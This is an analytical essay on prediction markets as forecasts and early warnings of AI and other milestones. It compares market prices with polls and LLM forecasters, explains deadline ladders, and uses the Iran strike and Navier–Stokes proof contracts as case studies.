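Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll's forecasts. The poll became more accurate than the market when its participants worked in teams and the researchers weighted and adjusted their forecasts. The researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then corrected for the tendency of averages to be too cautious. The poll's advantage was largest at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time.

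That last finding is relevant to AI milestones, many of which have deadlines months or years away. A poll doesn't tie up money, so a participant who believes 1% can simply enter 1%. But the questions were about world politics, and the poll needed organizers who tracked each person's accuracy. An ordinary survey of AI experts, with one unweighted answer per person, resembles the version that was less accurate than the market.

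### Can a language model improve on the price?

Language models offer a third kind of forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten AI agents separately search the news and estimate a probability. A supervising program finds where they disagree and searches for answers. Because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, a final step moves the combined forecast further away from 50%.

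The researchers tested the system on 322 contracts about politics, economics, AI and technology that settled in April and May 2025. They chose contracts that had been open for at least a week and had at least 5,000 units traded, and asked for a forecast of each at five dates. A second test used 76 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting ability. These are the Brier scores:

| Forecast | 322 liquid contracts, five dates each | 76 ForecastBench questions |
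|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 | 0.075 |
| Price and AIA Forecaster combined | 0.106 | 0.079 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.132 | 0.110 |
| People with outstanding forecasting records | not tested | 0.074 |

On the liquid contracts, the price was more accurate than the system's forecast, but combining the two was slightly more accurate than using the price alone. The best combination gave the price a weight of 67% and the system 33%, so a price of 60 cents and a system forecast of 90% produced a combined forecast of 70%. The margin of error on the system's weight runs from 12% to 47%, so its contribution is unlikely to be zero.

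This shows that even actively traded prices left some room for improvement, but not that the system had information traders had missed. Averaging two imperfect estimates usually cancels some of their errors, even when both are based on the same news.

The ForecastBench result is weaker evidence against the accuracy of markets than it appears. ForecastBench draws its questions from Manifold, Polymarket and Metaculus, so some of its market prices came from play money or a poll. It also used only 76 questions, so the system's best weight could be anywhere from 42% to 100%.

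In tests on past events, search results may also contain the answer. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. When they replaced the system's forecast with 50% on every question that raised repeated warnings, its score worsened by less than 1%. They also tested the system on contracts that were still open in August 2025. On the 64 that closed that month, the system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, but the sample is too small to show which is more accurate.

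Search was essential in the live test. Without it, the system scored 0.361, worse than answering 50% every time. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six language models on general knowledge alone, using 3,000 settled Polymarket questions with no news or prices. On the questions that settled from mid-2025 onward, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, slightly better than the 0.216 from always answering with the overall payout rate. Newer versions did no better than older ones.

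On up to 95 science and technology questions in that later group, the Claude models scored between 0.159 and 0.190. These scores may slightly overstate their accuracy, since some of the models had training data from after mid-2025 that could have included a few answers. However, the oldest of the four models was the most accurate, so remembered answers probably didn't affect the scores much.

Li and colleagues didn't compare the models with market prices, and their questions differ from Bridgewater's, so the two sets of scores can't show whether language models became more accurate relative to markets in 2026. Neither study tested Claude Opus 5 or anything newer. A forecaster with a better model and good search may now be as accurate as prices in liquid markets. If so, those prices should also improve, because traders can use the same tools.

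### Could announced targets be overpriced?

Prices may be too high when a question asks whether somebody will reach a goal they set for themselves. Chen and colleagues found that final prices in Manifold's markets on personal goals were 4.4 points too high on average, and 9.4 points too high among contracts that ended between 20 and 80 cents. According to their fitted curve, people reached a personal goal priced at 50 cents about 39% of the time. Events outside the market creator's life happened 47% of the time at that price.

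Personal goals were overpriced because of traders other than the person who set the goal. Nearly all markets opened at 50%. During the first day, these traders lowered the price of outside events by an average of 4.5 points, toward the rate at which such events happen, but lowered the price of personal goals by only 0.8 points. They did lower prices enough for outcomes the person would not want, such as falling ill. Perhaps they took a stated goal as evidence that it would happen, or wanted the person to succeed.

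The same error may affect contracts on AI companies' announced targets, though nobody appears to have tested this. Like a person who has set a personal goal, a laboratory that promises a model by summer controls much of the outcome and knows its own progress, while most traders know little beyond the promise.

Traders respond to such promises. On 27 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would release Grok 4 just after 4 July. Alur and colleagues show that the price of a contract on Grok 4 being released by the end of the year then jumped to between 95 and 99 cents. The contract paid out in July, so the traders were right, but its deadline allowed for almost six months of delay. If traders overprice announced targets, the error should be easier to find in contracts whose deadline is the promised date.

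The comparison is doubtful because half of the personal-goal markets had nine or fewer traders besides the creator, while a major AI release attracts far more. Companies also have public records of meeting or missing their dates, though a record alone may not be enough to prevent overpricing. Manifold shows how a user's earlier goals turned out, yet mid-priced contracts were overpriced by 13.7 points for people with at least 30 settled goals and by 6.6 points for people with none.

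A researcher could test the conjecture by listing companies' announced deadlines before the outcomes are known, then comparing contracts on those deadlines with equally priced contracts on milestones that no company has promised. Even if the announced targets turned out to be overpriced, subtracting a fixed discount from each price would help only a little. On Manifold, a correction based on earlier markets improved the Brier score for personal goals by just 1.5%, because the main problem was that prices poorly distinguished people who would succeed from those who would not.

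## How much warning do the prices give?

Prices can be accurate and still give no warning of the events that happen. Fan and colleagues found that 74% of the Yes/No contracts Polymarket had settled by September 2026 ended at No. Someone who answered "no" to every question would have been right about those contracts but given no warning of any that ended at Yes.

In March 2025, Polymarket reported its own accuracy as 90.4% one month before settlement, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50 cents. This figure doesn't show how many of the events that happened were priced below 50 cents a month earlier. Suppose 26 of 100 contracts pay out and, at that accuracy, about ten prices are wrong. All ten could be low prices on events that happened, which is more than a third of the 26, or all ten could be high prices on events that didn't happen, in which case none of the 26 were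 missed.

Recall differs between them. It is the share of events that happened which were priced at 50 cents or more at a given time beforehand. Precision is the share of these warnings that turned out to be right.

### Strikes, ceasefires and interest rates

An article in a US Army intelligence bulletin proposed using Polymarket odds as early signs of security threats. To test this idea, Fan and colleagues started with 3,686 contracts on geopolitical conflicts. They kept the contracts that had paid out and that a single news report could settle, and merged those that depended on the same event. They also removed elections, scheduled events and several other kinds.

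An AI agent then searched the web twice for the first report that met each contract's resolution rule. If the two answers differed, it searched a third time to try to resolve the difference. The researchers dropped events whose times still differed by more than six hours or conflicted with the market's own record, which left 208. For comparison, they used 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks, whose dates traders know in advance.

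One day before the first report, the price was at least 50 cents for 109 of the 193 geopolitical events that had a contract by then (a recall of 56%) and for all 51 central-bank decisions. A week before, recall was 43% for geopolitical events and 98% for central-bank decisions. For geopolitical events, it rose to 64% six hours before the report and 78% one minute before. Some of this late rise may come from earlier reports that the searches missed, because the timing of the first reports is known only to within hours.

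These figures leave out events that had no contract yet. For 76 of the 208 events, the most heavily traded contract opened less than a week before the event. Counting events without a contract as failures to warn lowers recall to about 52% a day before and 27% a week before.

Recall also varied with the kind of event. A day before the report, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, but only 32 cents for military strikes and for ceasefires. Diplomats have to arrange meetings and often announce them, while attackers have good reason to hide strikes. Contracts with more trading gave no earlier warning than others.

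Prices gave much less warning when the event happened close to the deadline, as traders often expected it to happen later. Among contracts that paid out, the median price a day before the event was 10 cents if the deadline fell within a day after the event, and 78 cents if it fell at least 90 days after.

### Whether and when

A deadline ladder can separate these two expectations. It is a set of contracts on the same event with different deadlines. Fan and colleagues treat the set as one forecast of the event's date. They mention an early example from 2003, when Andrew Leigh, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz used contracts on the removal of Saddam Hussein to estimate the risk of war by each of several dates.

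The price of a contract with deadline *d* splits into two factors:

*F*(*d*) = π*G*(*d*).

Here π is the price of the contract with the latest deadline, which gives the chance that the event happens by then. *G*(*d*) is the chance that it happens by *d*, if it happens by the latest deadline. A contract with a later deadline should never cost less than one with an earlier deadline, so where neighboring prices break this order, the method first averages them.

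On 21 February 2026, a week before the American strike, the Iran contracts discussed earlier cost 20 cents for a strike by 28 February, 63 cents for one by 31 March and 75 cents for one by 31 December. The chance of a strike by the end of the year was therefore π = 0.75. If a strike came by then, the chance that it came by 28 February was 0.20/0.75, or about 0.27, and the chance that it came by 31 March was 0.63/0.75, or 0.84.

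Twenty-five contracts on the strike were still trading that day. Seven had deadlines before the strike, and all seven were correctly priced below 50 cents. The other 18 resolved Yes when the strike happened, but only eight of them were priced above 50 cents, a recall of 44%, even though traders thought a strike was likely.

To measure how much prices revealed about each part, the researchers used the log score, the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. It turns the product into a sum. With only the three deadlines above, the 21 February prices score

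log₂ 0.20 = log₂ 0.75 + log₂ 0.27,

or −2.3 = −0.4 − 1.9 bits. A perfect forecast scores zero, so most of the shortfall came from the timing.

The prices still contained some information about the date. If the same 75% had been spread evenly over the rest of the year, a strike by 28 February would have had only a 3% chance, and the timing score would have been −4.6 bits. Traders scored 2.7 bits higher.

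That day was unusually informative. Over 12,573 daily readings of 282 ladders, prices gave an average of 0.25 bits of information about whether the event would happen, beyond its base rate, and 0.04 bits about when, beyond an even spread across dates. Timing therefore made up only about one eighth of the information, and nearly all of it came from days when π was already at least one half. The ladders cover only 45 storylines, such as the confrontation between the United States and Iran, and the margin of error for the timing information includes zero.

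The Iran prices were also wrong in both directions. The contract for a strike by 31 January reached 78 cents on 14 January and paid nothing. The contract for a strike by 28 February traded near 60 cents at the end of January, then fell to 7 cents the day before the strike.

The earliest deadline whose contract traded at 50 cents or more was usually too late as an estimate of when the event would happen. For 42 events with a suitable series of deadlines, that date fell a median of 18 days after the event, and within three days of it in only 11 cases. For another eight events, no contract was priced as high as 50 cents.

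### Do some accounts know the date?

Some traders seem to be good at timing. Fan and colleagues identified accounts that had made unusual profits from timing on the earlier half of the ladders. On the later half, 22.5% of those accounts had significant profits again, compared with 9.0% of other accounts.

But their trades did not help predict an event within days, and neither did any other group's. In the test for a three-day warning, prices alone scored 0.935 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding each group's purchases over the previous 24 hours lowered the score to 0.923.

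The test can't rule out that a few people knew about particular strikes, because it averages over all ladders and one person may trade from several accounts. The study is also descriptive and covers only one platform and one subject, so its findings may not hold for technology.

### What could anyone know beforehand?

People plan product releases for weeks, as they do diplomatic meetings, and hints get out. Contracts on releases should therefore have high recall, at least if the deadline leaves plenty of time. For example, the June contract on GPT-5.5 was at almost 97% six days before the launch, although that price gave little warning of the date.

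Employees can reveal a plan by trading on it. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, concerns a market that revealed a planned public statement about AI. Commenters disagreed about whether the market had "predicted" the statement, because someone had seen it in advance, but the distinction hardly matters to a reader who only wants the warning.

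A benchmark score that rises gradually gives a different kind of warning, because everyone can see how far it is from the milestone. In the earlier example of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the trend forecast of 23 April 2026 gave the record a 62% chance of reaching 165 by 7 August. Extending the same formula to 31 December gives 98%. On a ladder with these two deadlines, π would be 0.98 and *G* for August would be 0.63.

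The record missed the August deadline but had reached 173 by late November. The forecast correctly predicted, months ahead, that the index would reach 165, but it gave better-than-even odds that this would happen by August. Prices based on the trend would have done the same. They would do worse on a benchmark whose rate of progress has just changed. In the METR contract, for example, the range that turned out to be correct had cost 13 cents.

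Sudden breakthroughs are most like military strikes, but they are harder to foresee because they don't follow a decision that could leak, as a strike does. Nobody knows that a proof will exist until a researcher or an AI system finds it, so market prices can't reflect that knowledge beforehand. At most, traders can judge how often such breakthroughs happen.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that such a flow can break down. An unreleased AI system found the proof, and OpenAI also published a version in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof uses. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved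 One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents.

Very little time passed between the work and the announcement. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, gives the sequence of events:

| Date | Event | Who could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge have a breakthrough on related problems | the two mathematicians and people close to them |
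| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumors of solutions and sets its agents to work | a wider circle of mathematicians and AI researchers |
| 5 September | the agents complete their proof | OpenAI staff |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces the result | everyone |

A month before the announcement, OpenAI hadn't begun to look for the proof. A week before, the agents were just starting. No one could have known about the proof itself until the last three days. Cook records in *Navier-Stokes in the news* that rumors reached the public around the time of the announcement.

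Several contracts concerned these problems, but none asked simply whether somebody would announce a solution to Navier–Stokes in 2026:

| Contract | Last recorded price before the announcement | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Any Millennium problem solved by the end of 2025 (Polymarket) | settled at No | an award or solution announced by Clay |
| Next Millennium Prize awarded before 2027 (Kalshi) | 3 cents, 8 June 2026 | an official award |
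| Next Millennium Prize awarded before 2035 (Kalshi) | 58 cents, 8 June 2026 | an official award |
| Google DeepMind's team solves Navier–Stokes by 2027 (Manifold) | 13%, 11 March 2026 | a solution by that team |
| AI solves a Millennium problem before 2035 (Manifold) | 50%, 7 February 2026 | a solution without human help |

The Polymarket contract had the broadest resolution rule, but it expired eight months too early. Struct's *Will a Millennium Prize Problem be solved before the end of 2025?* lists 228 traders and $50,000 in volume, and Orrery's *Resolution Risk* shows that the contract settled at No.

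The Kalshi prices dated closest to the announcement, in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, are from three months before it, so they can't show whether traders reacted to the rumors a week or a day beforehand. Kalshi also bars anyone with important private information from trading, so Buckmaster and Alpöge, whose trades could have given the earliest warning, were not allowed to trade.

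Anyone waiting for the DeepMind contract to rise as a warning of a solution would have been misled. Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* stood at 22% in December 2025, when its description quoted a newspaper's claim that a solution was "imminent". By March it was at 13%, somewhat lower than the 17% expected from the passing of time alone. News that OpenAI had solved the problem first should have lowered the price further, since only a solution by DeepMind's team counted.

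The contracts on AI came closest to the right question. In July 2025, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem* listed a 40% chance that an AI would solve one of the problems by the end of 2028, and a 50% chance before 2030. At a constant monthly chance of a solution, 40% by the end of 2028 implies about 16% by 8 September 2026. That was a serious warning of an event many people would have dismissed, but readers could not have predicted the date from it.

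These prices were rough, however. Another copy from the same month, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, shows 31%, less than the price for the earlier deadline even though it allows more time. The rules also leave room for dispute. The creator of the 2035 contract wrote on Manifold that a human can't provide any part of the solution, but OpenAI's staff directed the agents after hearing about other people's work.

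### Reading the Millennium Prize ladder

Kalshi's contracts form a rough technology ladder, if a prize that an AI system might win counts as technology. Octagon AI (2026), a site that analyzes Kalshi markets, recorded the prices in April, two months before the Solflare copy. In the table, *G* is each June price divided by the June price for 2035, as in the Iran example. The last column shows the same 58% spread evenly over the whole period.

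| Prize awarded before | April price | June price | June share, *G* | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6 | 3 | 5% | 6 |
| 2028 | 16 | 13 | 22% | 15 |
| 2029 | 21 | 33 | 57% | 23 |
| 2030 | 33 | 38 | 66% | 30 |
| 2035 | 57 | 58 | 100% | 58 |

Between April and June, π barely changed, but the chance that a prize awarded before 2035 would come before 2029 rose from 37% to 57%. Traders seemed to expect an earlier prize without becoming more confident that there would be one.

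The June price of 33 cents can look like foresight, because OpenAI announced a solution in September. According to the website The Dreamers, the Clay Institute considers a solution only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. A prize before 2029 would therefore require publication before 2027. Read literally, the June price implied at least a 33% chance that somebody would publish a solution by the end of 2026.

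The prices of contracts with earlier deadlines are evidence against that reading. By the same rule, a prize before 2028 required a solution published by the end of 2025, and no such solution was known in June 2026, yet the contract cost 13 cents. If traders ignored the waiting period for that contract, they probably ignored it for the next one too. Trading was also thin, at 5,537 contracts in total by April, so one or two buyers could have produced the rise.

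OpenAI's announcement should have affected the contracts differently depending on their deadlines. A prize before 2029 would remain possible only if a journal published the proof within four months, so the contract for that date should have fallen if traders now read Clay's conditions. Traders had more reason to bid up the contracts for 2030 and 2035.

Kalshi's rule requires a positive proof and excludes counterexamples. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* explains that the problem is a yes-or-no question, so showing that a flow can break down would answer it. OpenAI's proof settles one of the official alternatives, but it is also a counterexample to the claim that flows always stay smooth. Traders could therefore foresee both the proof and the prize and still lose money, as some did on Polymarket's Olympiad contract.

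### Contracts that open late or never

Platforms tend to list a question after people have started talking about it. The LK-99 contracts opened after the claim, and Manifold's contract on the 2025 FrontierMath score opened after o3's jump, so their prices could not have given any warning of those events.

Smithsonian Magazine also mentions sudden results in 2026 on a problem posed by Paul Erdős and on the Jacobian conjecture. To give warning of results like these, a platform would have to list hundreds of open problems, most of which would attract no traders. Trading is often light even on the contracts that exist. ACDC found that half of all Polymarket contracts settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026 drew less than $5,817 in trading.

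Other questions, including some of the most important, are missing from the markets because they are hard to settle. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of whether making AI models larger will lead to AGI. The answer may be many years away, and traders would have to agree on a rule for deciding it.

### Where to set the alarm

Recall at 50 cents treats that price as the alarm level, but nothing requires a reader to wait so long. Suppose a precaution costs *c*, and being caught without it costs *L*. If the chance of the event is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average, so the precaution is worth taking when

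*p* > *c*/*L*.

A software company that could spend $10,000 to prepare for a rival's launch, and would lose $200,000 if caught unprepared, should prepare once the market price implies a 5% chance of the launch. If preparing cost $100,000, half the possible loss, the company should wait until the price implies a 50% chance.

A lower alarm level catches more events but causes more false alarms. Fan and colleagues measured this trade-off for warnings of an event within seven days. They compared the price of the first contract whose deadline was at least a week away with a seven-day probability taken from the whole ladder. If the nearest deadline is 30 days off and the contract costs 40 cents, the ladder method gives a chance of 1 − 0.60^(7/30), or 11%, for the coming week. The contract's price overstates the seven-day chance because the contract also covers the other 23 days.

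An event followed within a week on 494 of the 12,573 daily readings, or 3.9%. The numbers of false alarms below follow from the published percentages:

| Reading | Alarm level | Share of the 494 days caught | Share of alarms that were right | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single contract | 50 cents | 43.5% | 24.1% | about 680 |
| Whole ladder | 50% | 18.8% | 44.5% | about 120 |
| Single contract | low enough to catch half | 50% | 21.1% | about 920 |
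| Whole ladder | low enough to catch half | 50% | 26.5% | about 690 |

A reader of the whole ladder could catch half of these days only by setting the alarm at a level where about one alarm in four was right. Compared with an alarm at 50%, this lower level caught about 150 more days but raised about 720 more alarms. That is worthwhile if being unprepared is at least five times as bad as taking a precaution.

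On technology contracts, the pricing errors that affect distant deadlines can set off an alarm with a low threshold. If money tied up in a contract earns nothing, a two-year contract can stay at 8 cents even when careful traders put the chance at 1%, and an alarm set at 5% would then never switch off.

Thin trading causes false alarms too. In early February 2026, Kalshi's contract on a Millennium Prize before 2028 reached 40 cents, then fell to 16 on 10 February. The contract for 2035 rose from 49 to 74 cents on 2 February and had fallen to 58 two days later. Octagon AI attributes the rise to an essay by Stephen Wolfram on one of the problems, but its explanations are machine-written, and the essay didn't claim a solution. Waiting for a rise to last a week before issuing a warning would have prevented a false alarm from the 2035 contract, but it would also have ruled out a warning based on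 the Navier–Stokes rumors of 1 September.

### When people act on the price

A warning can lead someone to prevent the event it concerns. Suppose a regulator watches a contract on whether a company will release a risky AI model, and steps in if the price reaches 50 cents. The chance of a release is 60% if the regulator does nothing and 20% if it steps in. Any price of 50 cents or more is then too high, because the regulator will step in, and any lower price is too low, because it won't. No steady price can be accurate, and the contract would probably hover around 50 cents while traders guessed what the regulator would do.

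A gradual response allows a stable price, but makes that price harder to interpret. If the chance of a release is 60% without precautions, and each cent in the price lowers that chance by half a percentage point, the price settles at 40 cents, because 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40. That forecast is correct, but someone who read it as the chance without precautions would underestimate the danger by a third. Warnings that lead people to prevent a release also count as false alarms in the record, which makes precision look worse than it is.

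Prices can also influence the announcements they are meant to predict. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) confirms that OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, and the company says rumors of solved Millennium problems inspired it. A sudden jump in a public price could start such a race as easily as those rumors did. If the two mathematicians' friends had bought Kalshi contracts in August, their purchases might have helped prompt a rival's announcement.

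### The case for using them

Imperfect warnings can still be much better than none. In the geopolitical study, half of the dangerous weeks had an alarm, and 26.5% of alarms were correct, about seven times the base rate of 3.9%. Prices also reduced error by 28%, as measured by the log score, in forecasts of whether an event would happen. The ladder method needs only the listed prices, and a computer model that Fan and colleagues trained on other ladders did no better.

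A price also helps readers judge the news. Astral Codex Ten describes following the Iranian protests of January 2026 and finding it hard to tell how much they mattered, until a contract gave a 20% chance that the Supreme Leader would lose power by the end of the month. That price left the outcome uncertain, but it ruled out both the view that the protests were bound to succeed and the view that they were hopeless. Announcements by AI companies are at least as hard for an outsider to judge.

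Many decisions about technology don't depend on an exact date. People who fund benchmarks need to know whether the current one will be too easy by next year, because a new one takes months to build. In April 2026 they could have acted on a 98% chance that a score would be reached by December, whether it came in July or October. But someone who must decide this week whether to delay a launch or disconnect a system needs precise timing, which prices have been worst at forecasting.
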